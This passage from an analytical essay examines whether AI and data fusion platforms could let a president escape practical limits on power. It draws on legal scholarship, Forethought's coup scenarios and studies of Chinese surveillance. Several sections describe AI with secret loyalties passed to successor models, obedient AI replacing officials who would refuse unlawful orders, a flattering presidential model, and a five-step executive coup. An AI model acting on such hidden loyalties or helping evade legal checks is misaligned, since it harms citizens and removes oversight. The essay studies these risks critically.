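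Slowness is a different kind of protection, and it does much more for thousands of protesters or millions of voters than for a few prominent opponents. Suppose a clerk needs two days to collect one person's records from separate offices, but one minute on a joined platform. Collecting records on 11,000 people, the number on the IRS list, would take one clerk about 100 years from the separate offices and 23 working days on the platform. For ten people, it would take 20 days or ten minutes, and a president determined to ruin ten rivals can spare a clerk for 20 days.

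Democracies often slow their governments on purpose, for example by making the police get a warrant. The Privacy Act's notices and waiting periods are also deliberate delays. Congress passed them and can repeal them, so they are as legitimate as any other law. Under the constitutional doctrine against "commandeering", the federal government may not order states to carry out its programmes. Paul Schwartz (2026), a law professor, would add a further barrier between Washington and the states by extending that protection to the personal data that states hold.

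Incompatible computers are much harder to defend, because nobody chose them as a safeguard and they obstruct a fraud auditor as much as someone compiling a list of enemies. That obstruction also disappears as software improves, without any legislature voting on it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, made a more useful distinction in a July 2026 report that MeriTalk describes. The group accepted that limited, targeted sharing between agencies can cut paperwork and help prevent fraud, but objected to consolidation beyond that. Sending the Treasury a list of deaths would easily qualify as limited, targeted sharing.

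## The case that AI removes the practical limits on executive power

With a joined platform, one clerk could collect files on 11,000 people in 23 working days, but somebody would still have to read them. If an investigator needed a day per file to find something worth charging, reading them all would take 44 people a year. Prosecutors would then have to bring the cases, and officers to make the arrests. Any of these people could refuse, stall or call a reporter.

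Some lawyers and AI researchers think this need for people has restrained executives more than the law has, and that AI will remove it. They note that every ruler, even a dictator, depends on the cooperation of many others. AI reduces the number of people a government needs to find someone, decide what to do about them and then do it. The executive can start using AI sooner than courts or legislatures can. The existing checks also date from a time when governments acted slowly, through human officials who could object. If all this is right, a president's power can grow a great deal without any change in the law.

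### How many people a government needs

The claim about cooperation has the most historical support. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, which spreads power through society. Davidson adds, in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that aspiring autocrats can rarely seize power openly because they must give their supporters some plausible justification.

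Elected presidents also depend on people who may not cooperate. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, quotes Harry Truman's prediction about General Dwight Eisenhower, who was about to succeed him: "he'll say, 'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen." Rozenshtein thinks this kind of practical difficulty has always been the real constraint on presidents.

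The more people who work on a government's secret, unlawful project, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance that at least one exposes the project is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 86% for 2,000 people and 2% for 20.

Those two numbers come from Rozenshtein's claim that 20 people using AI now do work that once took 2,000 on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses video. AI will reduce the staff needed for many other jobs by much less. But the calculation may also understate the change, because a leader who needs only 20 people can pick the 20 most loyal.

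The claim that the executive will benefit first is more debatable. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, argue that AI is easier to centralise than human skill, because whoever controls the data centres and the model files controls the labour. The executive, with one person at its head, can exploit this more easily than Congress, whose members are divided by party, and it has far more tasks to automate. But they concede that governments are slow and clumsy at adopting software.

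Some evidence suggests that federal agencies are adopting AI hastily. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 to speed up their use of AI, and a year later the federal inventory listed 3,611 uses. Only half of those were running or in pilot, however, and it is hard to tell from the count how much work the AI does.

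Daniel Filan, the podcaster who interviewed Davidson, objected that the president's opponents can use AI too. Davidson replied that they can use it for analysis and advice, but the government decides which AI runs on its systems, and only that AI can act with official authority. This seems right, since a senator could use AI for legal advice but could not install it in the immigration service. The executive's advantage therefore does not depend entirely on speed.

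### From collection to action

Rozenshtein describes government AI as a pipeline with three stages: collection, analysis and execution. His examples of collection include Maven and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with more than 60 billion images. For analysis, he cites FINRA, the financial industry's own regulator, which scans 600 billion transactions a day, and FBI software that rates calls to the bureau's tip line for threat and credibility. He also places Palantir in this stage because its systems connect databases across dozens of agencies. He illustrates execution with an AI-controlled F-16 that fought human pilots in mock dogfights and with federal software that blocks suspicious network connections.

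A data fusion platform also covers the last stage, since officials can issue instructions through it. Rozenshtein's examples, such as FINRA's software and the fighter jet, mostly cover only one stage each. A fusion platform is an obvious place to connect the stages, so that a camera sighting comes in, a model ranks it, and an instruction goes out to an officer.

From there Rozenshtein derives five mechanisms that could concentrate power in the White House. Four of them widen what a president can do.

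| Mechanism | What limits presidents now | What Rozenshtein expects AI to change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Wars and crises come to an end | AI-enabled attacks become a constant threat, and surveillance that began in one crisis stays on for the next |
| Perfect enforcement | Agencies cannot pursue every violation | Software finds every violation and issues an order for each |
| Information dominance | Each message takes staff time and money | AI writes persuasive messages for each citizen at almost no cost |
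| The national security "black box" | Congress and the courts have time to learn what happened and object | Secret systems act within seconds or minutes, and nobody can fully explain their choices |

These mechanisms vary in strength. Rozenshtein says emergencies used to be rare and temporary, but he also counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force, so that limit was failing before AI arrived. The argument about information dominance is stronger legally than politically. American courts treat the government's own speech as largely outside the First Amendment, so a president could lawfully send every voter a different message. Joined records would help tailor the messages, but voters may not believe them, however many they receive.

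The black box is mainly a military problem. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a foreign AI probes the electricity grid at 3:47 a.m., and an American system launches a counterattack within a second. By 3:51 the system has disrupted the attacker's military networks, and a human officer learns of the counterattack only then. The president finds out at breakfast. This would weaken Congress's control over war, but the president loses control too, so the scenario is an awkward fit for an argument about presidential power.

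### Finding every visa overstay

Perfect enforcement depends most on data platforms. Rozenshtein asks what would happen if a president told the Department of Homeland Security to build a single system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa. On a fusion platform, the software might first compare arrivals with departures. For each person with no recorded departure, it could then search licence, tax or employment files for a current address and send an order to an officer. Immigration and Customs Enforcement would no longer set priorities. Its officers would carry out the system's orders, which could run into the millions.

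The president would have a respectable legal case for pursuing every visa overstay. The Constitution's Take Care Clause requires presidents to see that the laws are "faithfully executed". Courts have usually let agencies ignore some violations because agencies lack the resources to pursue them all. If software ends that shortage, a president could argue that full enforcement is merely thorough or, more boldly, that it is compulsory, since Congress wrote the law and nothing now prevents its full execution.

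The rights to equal protection and due process could end up helping the president, though they might seem to stand in the way. Equal protection may favour a system that treats identical violations identically, which officers often fail to do. Due process may favour it too, if the system makes fewer mistakes than human officers.

An automated system that seems more accurate than human officers can still make more mistakes if it checks many more people. Suppose officers pursue 100,000 people a year and are wrong about 2% of them, which makes 2,000 mistakes. A system that wrongly flags only one in a thousand lawful residents would make 300,000 mistakes if it checked 300 million of them. False matches made when agencies link their records would add to this.

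Full enforcement would also make the law harsher. Congress often set severe penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would focus on serious cases and ignore most minor ones. If every minor case led to a penalty, total punishment would rise sharply even though Congress had not voted to increase it.

In practice, the need for people would still limit enforcement. Software can write a million orders in an afternoon, but officers have to carry them out and judges have to hear the cases. Rozenshtein himself wrote only of "near-perfect" enforcement in an abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025). The limit is much weaker where the penalty is itself a change to a database, such as stopping a benefit payment, suspending a licence or removing a name from the voter roll, because no officer has to enforce it in person.

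AI-assisted enforcement would help an incumbent more if it were selective. According to Forethought, governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full, and cheap AI labour would let leaders turn those powers on political opponents. Software could find everyone's violations while officials decided whose to punish. Even-handed enforcement would not obviously entrench anyone, because a president who enforced every tax and traffic rule against every voter would soon be unpopular with most of them.

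Rozenshtein allows for politically selective prosecution when he says that discretion would become a choice. Each case would rest on a real violation, so a victim would struggle to prove a political motive. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the legal rules on selective prosecution need rethinking.

### The president's oracle

The fifth mechanism tightens the president's control over officials. The Supreme Court has already strengthened the president's legal control. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, it held that a president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission and other "independent" agencies without cause, according to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026). This moves the law towards the theory of the unitary executive, in which all executive power belongs to the president. But a president who can dismiss the head of an agency still doesn't know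 what nearly three million employees are doing, a problem Rozenshtein thinks AI could solve.

An executive could use AI to check officials' loyalty by reading what they write. Rozenshtein writes that in early 2025, after the administration's "Fork in the Road" email offered federal workers a choice between new conditions and resignation, DOGE used Meta's free Llama 2 model to classify the replies. He says DOGE later asked workers to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to judge whose work was essential. A model that can do this could also search emails and chat messages for signs of disloyalty. A data platform's audit log would add a record of officials' searches.

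Rozenshtein was more cautious that December, when he spoke to the law professor Jack Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He said he was relying on press reports, did not know how far DOGE had got with the emails, and considered DOGE largely a shambles. The episode shows that officials had the idea, but it is weak evidence that they could carry it out across the government.

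Rozenshtein and Goldsmith call the more ambitious use an "oracle". Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, giving more weight to recent ones. Officials would have to consult the model before they issued a wetlands permit or changed a rule on organic labels. White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its answers and correct the model where its answers didn't match the president's views. The model would in effect give officials a presidential opinion on thousands of questions the president had never considered.

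Goldsmith doubted that anyone could train a model on the wishes of a president who keeps changing his mind. He cited the second strike on a boat during the American campaign off Venezuela, a strike Donald Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein conceded that AI would be least useful in such prominent cases. But he said the model would only need to follow the president's wishes more closely than career officials do, across the many small decisions that political appointees never see.

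Rozenshtein's most convincing example is asylum. An agency could already run every application through a scoring model, and the White House could then make asylum easy or almost impossible to obtain by adjusting the score. To get the same result from human officers, it would have to retrain or replace many of them. Rozenshtein guesses that rulings on individual cases, including benefits and import fees, make up 99% of what the executive does by volume, so there would be many other decisions to control this way.

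Goldsmith asked why any of this would be bad if voters chose the president and the AI obeyed the law. Rozenshtein answered that nobody yet knows how to make sure the AI obeys the law, and asked people to imagine the other party controlling the same system. Goldsmith was also very sceptical that the US government was competent to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it would not manage the all-embracing version, but said that even a 10% more powerful executive would be a very big deal.

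That claim is much easier to defend, but it has less to do with entrenchment. Stricter control over asylum makes a president more effective while in office, but a successor can loosen it. The greater danger is in offices that exist to restrain the president. Forethought singles out electoral commissions, where officials who can refuse an improper order protect voters' chance to remove the government.

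### Checks that rely on people

O'Keefe and colleagues examine how the same change affects the checks on executive power, and they identify four structural risks. The first is that fewer officials would resist unlawful orders. The law protects civil servants from punishment for refusing to break it, while those who do break it may face prosecution under a later president. Many officials also have moral limits of their own. AI would have none of these incentives by default, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect its makers to optimise it for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. The argument depends on that default, since developers can also train a model to refuse.

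A government with fewer human staff would also have fewer whistleblowers. Conscientious insiders helped expose the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. An AI system built to keep secrets will not leak them to the press, so officials may be tempted to give it the work they most want to hide. On Palantir's platforms, its actions might even be harder to trace than a person's, because exported logs have gaps.

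However, Snowden, a single contractor, could reveal so much because a few computer systems held so much information. A government that relies on a few joined systems has fewer people who might leak, but each of them may be able to reveal far more.

The third risk is that AI could let agencies act before courts can stop them. Courts protect people best when they can block an action before it takes effect. If an agency used AI to cancel 50,000 work permits overnight, a judge who ruled the next morning would be too late to prevent the harm. The permit holders would have to seek a remedy afterwards, and money is hard to win from the federal government. A fast system could restore the permits as quickly as it cancelled them once a court ordered it to, but a court cannot give back a vote to someone who discovers on election day that their name is no longer on the roll.

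O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that AI could hide who is responsible. A person can usually find out whether an armed man at the door is a federal officer, but software could break into a rival politician's email without any sign that it works for the government. This risk seems less closely tied to data platforms than the others, because searches on a platform run under accounts that the agency controls. It would matter more after a search, when someone used or leaked the results.

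### From backsliding to a coup

None of these risks requires a president who plans to stay in office unlawfully, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider leaders who have such plans. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. With such AI, they see three developments that would make coups more likely, even in established democracies.

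The most straightforward way AI could remove the practical limits on executive power is by giving a single leader a workforce of loyal AI systems. In one scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks on legality. Some officials resign in protest, but the president keeps replacing staff with AI, and the courts allow it.

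AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the government while working for someone else. The person most likely to build in such a loyalty is the head of an AI company. If the company's AI systems design their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems used by the armed forces.

Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. This might happen if only one company or state project can afford to build it, or if a president demands sole use of it on national security grounds.

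Davidson told Filan that a president needs secrecy less than a company does. A commander-in-chief can openly claim that military AI ought to follow orders from the top. A company that planted a hidden loyalty in a model would risk someone finding it years later by testing a stored copy. Davidson also thinks openly loyal AI could be enough for a coup, but he is much less sure that exclusive access alone would be.

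Several of the report's routes to a coup use military force and depend little on data platforms. A leader could command military robots whose designers never decided whether the robots should put the law above the leader's orders. Plotters could also hack the robots, activate a secret loyalty in them or secretly build a new force. They might not need many machines, because human coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other units did not intervene. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters mainly have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded.

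They matter more on the slower route, which Forethought calls backsliding, where a head of state removes checks one at a time from inside the political system. AI could make this easier by causing mass job losses and turmoil. It might also let a government fund itself with taxes from AI companies, as some oil states do with oil revenue, and so care less about its citizens' prosperity. Cheap AI labour would expand what the state can do, and loyal AI would replace officials who might refuse orders.

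The report's scenario for such an "executive coup" unfolds in steps:

1. A head of state moves all advanced AI development into one government agency, citing national security, and gains exclusive personal access to it.
2. The ruling party uses the AI to design its campaigns and wins elections by landslides.
3. The government watches the population and takes selected opponents to court.
4. It secretly carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency.
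5. With few effective checks left, the head of state dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a new body.

A data fusion platform would be most useful in the third step, which does not need superhuman AI. Officials could use software that agencies can already buy to search joined files for opponents' weaknesses. The second step is much more speculative. It requires AI that persuades voters far better than anything rival parties can use, and those parties would have strong reasons to object to the first step. Davidson himself expects strategic planning to develop later than skills such as coding, because it is harder to train a model on plans whose results take a long time to appear.

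Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Its leaders did not need advanced AI to make that change. The example makes it credible that leaders can entrench their power gradually, but it doesn't show how much AI would add to what a determined leader can already achieve with loyal judges and legislators.

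### How good the AI would have to be

The three accounts ask for very different technology, so someone can accept one and reject another.

| Account | The AI it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rozenshtein | Models that sort information and follow a president's wishes better than human officials do | Now, or within three to five years of late 2025 |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Existing systems for many of the risks; agents as good as human experts at any computer task for the graver ones | No date |
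| Forethought | AI better than top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, plus capable robots for the military routes | Plausibly within five or ten years of April 2025 |

Some forecasters now expect the most demanding kind of AI sooner than that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's revised forecast published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That second milestone is the closest to what the coup report assumes.

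Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this happening by now below 4%. This is strong evidence that their old model's forecasts were too slow. But it comes from one company, METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the forecasters warn that their hurried analysis may contain errors.

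In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives around a 20% chance of an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of computing power, and Erdil thinks there is not yet enough evidence that it can.

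If the faster forecast is right, the AI in the coup scenarios could exist before Americans choose their next president in November 2028. If full automation instead comes in 2040, the president elected in 2036 will be near the end of their term, and there will have been much more time to write rules.

Physical work may take longer to automate than office work. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That is far from replacing an infantry battalion, so a government could probably automate its clerks and analysts well before its soldiers. It would still have to buy the systems, connect them to its records and give them authority to act, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to trail private companies for some time in adopting AI.

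## The case that institutions and people matter more than software

Sceptics accept that AI will change how governments work, but they think a ruler's power depends on people's willingness to support it, which no database can supply. A president who had replaced every clerk and analyst with software would still need generals to obey, judges to go along and legislators to vote for budgets. Sceptics also argue that government software tends to arrive late and work badly, and that people who warn about it often accept vendors' claims as fact.

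### Rulers need allies

An authoritarian ruler can face an uprising by the public or a revolt by members of the ruling group. Sania and colleagues review research on how such rulers use institutions to manage both threats, sharing power with elites while repressing citizens. Even China's government has partners it can't easily do without. In Hendrix (2026), *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, the researchers Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo give the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba as examples.

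Force alone works poorly because large-scale, indiscriminate repression can bring sanctions, damage the economy, provoke a public backlash and split the elite (Xu 2020, *To Repress or to Co-opt?*). Stable dictatorships therefore win most people's acquiescence through economic growth and public services, and reserve force for selected opponents.

On this view, a data fusion platform might help a ruler catch plotters early, for example by revealing which colonel has been meeting an opposition politician. But it can't make the colonel's replacement loyal, and a ruler who punishes too many insiders gives the rest a reason to act together.

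Elected presidents need even more people to cooperate, including legislators and judges whom they can't dismiss. Earlier technology had the same limit. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that the telegraph let Abraham Lincoln command armies from Washington, but that General George McClellan could "happily ignore" the messages. Rozenshtein was arguing that information technology has always strengthened presidents, but the story supports the sceptics about equally well, because Lincoln dealt with McClellan by removing him from command, which presidents could do before the telegraph existed.

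The two sides disagree most about whether AI could replace the allies a ruler depends on. Past rulers had no alternative to human soldiers and officials, so there is no historical evidence of how a ruler with robot soldiers would fare. The sceptics have a much stronger case about the software that agencies can buy now, which finds and ranks people but doesn't physically protect a ruler.

### Slow, faulty and oversold

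In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, because inventing methods, turning them into products and adapting organisations to those products happen at different speeds. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

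Rozenshtein's system for finding every visa overstay would need more than a model that can read any document in the department's files. Engineers would have to make the model work with old travel and licence records. The department would then have to buy the system, train its staff, rewrite its procedures and defend the results in court. A president who started this work on inauguration day might have made little progress by the next election.

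Bad data would slow the work further. Sania and colleagues cite reports that many national police databases in the United States are routinely out of date or wrong. A platform that joins those databases spreads their errors to more users.

Sceptics also distrust the usual claims about what these systems can do, since many come from people who sell them. Michael McGrath, who said AI could "predict movements and patterns" from joined records, used to run a rival of Palantir. In March 2016 the Chinese state-owned military contractor CETC announced that it would build a system to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour. Human Rights Watch, in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), examined a police app for a platform that a CETC subsidiary supplied, and found that much of it seemed to run on simple if-then rules. Critics who repeat the word "predict" promote the company's product.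 They may also help the government, since people who overestimate its surveillance may be more afraid to protest.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make a related criticism of writers who imagine that artificial general intelligence will dissolve human institutions. Forethought's scenario of a president who fills the executive branch with loyal AI seems open to this objection, because it assumes that the courts would allow it. The scenario depends heavily on that assumption about how judges would act.

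Alarm about AI can also help someone concentrate power. Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would give more power to companies and governments. Forethought would presumably agree, since its "executive coup" scenario begins when a head of state cites national security to move all advanced AI into one agency.

Narayanan and Kapoor still take entrenchment seriously. In their essay, they list concentration of power, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance among the risks that even normal technology can bring, and they say these risks become far more important if AI is normal. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI is already causing.

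Some sceptical claims about AI's abilities are now out of date. Even Rozenshtein, who is no sceptic, said in December 2025 that AI agents could work for about five to fifteen minutes. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Narayanan's slides cite people creating simple apps as an example of early adoption, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It is no longer safe to assume that models are too weak to read a department's files, link its records or draft its orders. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people want it to be true.

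The claim about slow adoption has held up better, at least for governments. AI that writes software should make products faster to build, but it doesn't remove the need to hold procurement competitions or win lawsuits. Only half of the AI uses in the 2026 federal inventory were running or in pilot.

### More information for one person

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, agrees with Rozenshtein that AI could concentrate presidential power but disagrees about how. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he sees the greater opportunity in sending information up to one model in the Oval Office, rather than sending the president's opinions down to officials. The president would use a central "hub" connected to several AI agents, each with its own classified and unclassified data. One agent might cover defence and another the Treasury, or one might write briefings while another looked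 for flaws in a plan. If the briefing agent produced a false claim about an adversary, keeping the agents' data separate might stop the others from relying on it.

This would be much like a data fusion platform with a single user. DiNapoli thinks presidents will inevitably want one because business leaders already use AI this way. He cites research by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would let AI override a decision they had already planned. But SAP sells software to executives, so sceptics distrust figures like this.

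Most current limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says a president need not follow. Other limits would be harder to escape:

- The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, would still apply to monitoring people in the United States.
- The Presidential Records Act would probably cover some of the president's prompts and the model's answers. Congress could also refuse to fund the model unless it kept them.
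- Some decisions belong to the president alone. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has concluded, for example, that only the president can decide whether to approve a bill.

DiNapoli also warns that a model that flatters the president could create an echo chamber at the top of government. Goldsmith raised a similar objection to Rozenshtein's oracle, pointing out that officials who deliberate together can bring up facts the president didn't know. A president who replaced those officials with a flattering model might have orders followed more faithfully but know less when giving them. That could make the president easier to outmanoeuvre, but also more reckless.

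### Whether surveillance keeps rulers in power

Dictators struggle to identify their opponents, because people who oppose them have good reason to hide it. Xu argues that a government that can't tell its committed opponents from people with milder grievances has to spend money on services for everyone. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the government can arrest them instead, which is cheaper. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less generous public services.

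Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, which the police ministry proposed in 1998. Its first phase was an early form of data fusion that linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. If someone on a blacklist for petitioning the government booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

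Xu used data on about 3,000 counties and city districts. Local governments completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that didn't. The first phase raised local security spending by about 4% to 12%, depending on the estimation method. Counties with the system spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare than other counties. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly.

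For the second phase, which added street cameras, Xu compared 660 pilot counties and districts with the rest. The cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, a large increase relative to the average of 0.13.

These measures are imperfect because local security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, and the list of prisoners includes only cases that human rights organisations documented. By 2017 the two groups of counties had similar numbers of political prisoners again. Xu could not tell whether this was because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide. The study is good evidence that digital surveillance increased repression, but it did not test whether the extra repression kept anyone in power.

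*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to answering that question because it measures unrest. The paper combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of facial-recognition AI purchases by police and other security agencies, found by searching nearly three million government contracts. These agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after local unrest.

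This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, since the most restive places also buy the most. Beraja and colleagues got around the problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police cannot control. They asked whether weather that usually leads to unrest had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

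Here "AI" is the amount of AI the security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest expected from the weather. Both are measured in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. The estimates were 0.918 for *b* and −0.227 for *c*, so the estimated effect of the weather was 0.918 in a place with an average amount of police AI. In a place one standard deviation above average, it was 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691, about a quarter less.

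| What local agencies had bought | Change in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI for the police | About a quarter smaller |
| Facial-recognition AI and cameras for the police | At least half smaller |
| Cameras alone for the police | No clear change |
| Facial-recognition AI for agencies outside public security | No clear change |

The last row matters because well-run local governments might both buy more technology and have less unrest. If that explained the result, buying AI for hospitals and schools should also have been associated with less unrest.

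The evidence is far from conclusive. Although the weather varies by chance, the amount of AI each place bought does not, so some other difference between places could explain part of the result. The main estimate is significant only at the lenient 10% level, but it meets the usual 5% standard when the model accounts for more local conditions. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. Beraja and colleagues also do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

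Even so, the study is evidence against the view that software makes no difference to political control. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This supports the argument that AI reduces the number of people a government needs.

Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes people in China more compliant in daily life, but that the effect fades as they get used to it. Xu's *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020) describes an experiment with more than 500 students in which both digital surveillance and human informers discouraged civic participation. Digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the regime's legitimacy, which may make it more attractive to rulers.

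### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, is one of the most extreme known uses of data fusion. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has subjected the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass detention and tight controls on movement. Human Rights Watch says credible estimates put the number held in "political education" camps at up to one million. It obtained a copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform and hired the security company Cure53 to reverse-engineer it.

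The platform links information to each person's national identity number. Some of it comes from checkpoints, cameras, parcel deliveries and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials enter more through the app, including people's height, blood type, religious status and car colour. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. It also treats avoiding the front door, or using any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

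When something looks unusual, the platform sends an official to investigate:

| Information | What triggers an alert | What the official has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Someone uses an "unusual" amount | Whether there is an innocent reason, such as renovation or a new appliance |
| Petrol purchases | The buyer is not the car's registered owner | Why someone else is using the car |
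| Phone signals | A phone goes "off-grid" | Why the system lost track of it |
| Foreign travel | Someone stays abroad "too long" | Why they left and whom they know there |

The official then reports whether the person seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. The software for these alerts could be simple. Once the records are joined, it is easy to write a rule that compares the name on a petrol purchase with the name on a car's registration.

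But the platform needed many people. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit and monitor residents. That is one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, before counting the police. At the same ratio, a country of 300 million people would need about 4.6 million officials, more than the US government's nearly three million civilian employees. One official in Xinjiang said colleagues had worked so hard to keep up that their eyes were red. *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a similar mix of digital technology and grassroots organisations across China.

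The government also used the platform to control these officials. The app scored their performance and recorded their location when they submitted information. Officials who seemed disloyal risked being detained themselves. The software helped the government make its own staff obey, but it worked partly because the government could detain them.

Much of the work consisted of asking questions, filling in forms and deciding which cases to pursue. Today's AI could do a good deal of this, so the 2017 figure of 200,000 may overstate what a similar system would need now. People would still have to knock on doors, search cars and run the camps.

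Poor data gave people in Xinjiang little protection, because a government that doesn't have to justify its decisions can tolerate many mistakes. A woman who had left Xinjiang said an official accused her mother of lying when she said she had had her phone number for 11 years. The official insisted it was seven. The mother panicked and got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call her daughter.

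Human Rights Watch could not see how the central system analysed the data, because it had no password for the app and never connected to the platform's servers. One menu let officials record that a missing person had left Xinjiang, which suggests the platform had no link to similar systems elsewhere in China.

### What carries over to democracies

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without competitive elections or independent courts, so the studies of China cannot show that surveillance lets a government defeat those checks. The party greatly tightened its control over a minority in Xinjiang, but no election there could have removed it from power.

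The technical lessons carry over more easily. Joined records and simple rules are enough to produce long lists of people to investigate, and police with better software can do more with fewer officers. But being on a list has different consequences where courts are independent. An American detained for using too much electricity could ask a judge for release, tell a reporter and vote against the officials responsible.

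Such protections work only if someone uses them, and the record in democracies is mixed. Only one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared had been formally dismantled. It was a tool for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam, and city officials shut it down after audits for bias. Police in the United States and Britain were still expanding their number-plate and facial-recognition systems. The researchers did not study what might restrain these systems, so their comparison cannot show why Amsterdam shut its tool down.

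Russia holds elections but is not a democracy, and its experience is closer to entrenchment. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system for the metro, as a more convenient way to pay. In 2022 police used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any new protest had begun.

Venezuela is the most relevant case involving an elected president. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed a list of them across the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Xu cites research by Hsieh and colleagues, who found that after the list's release these voters' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

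This fits the definition of entrenchment better than anything in the Chinese studies, because the government was punishing people for using a lawful way to remove their leader. The figures do not show that the list helped Chávez stay in office. Sceptics could also point out that Maisanta was little more than a searchable list, which could hurt nobody until someone looked up a name and acted on it. But enough people did so to measurably lower the wages of Chávez's opponents.

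## Whether governments can leave their suppliers: the procurement records

Maisanta was simple enough for any Venezuelan office to run without outside help. But an agency that uses a data fusion platform usually needs the company that made it, because the company owns the source code and repairs the software. The agency can come to depend on its supplier so heavily that leaving would be costly or impractical, which economists call vendor lock-in.

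If dependence on a supplier grows through routine contract renewals, a government can end up with a far more powerful platform than anyone publicly decided to buy. A later government that wanted to dismantle the platform might find that officials could no longer do their ordinary work without it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a good case for studying both problems because it has had to explain in writing, several times, why it would consider only Palantir.

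### How one purchase led to the next

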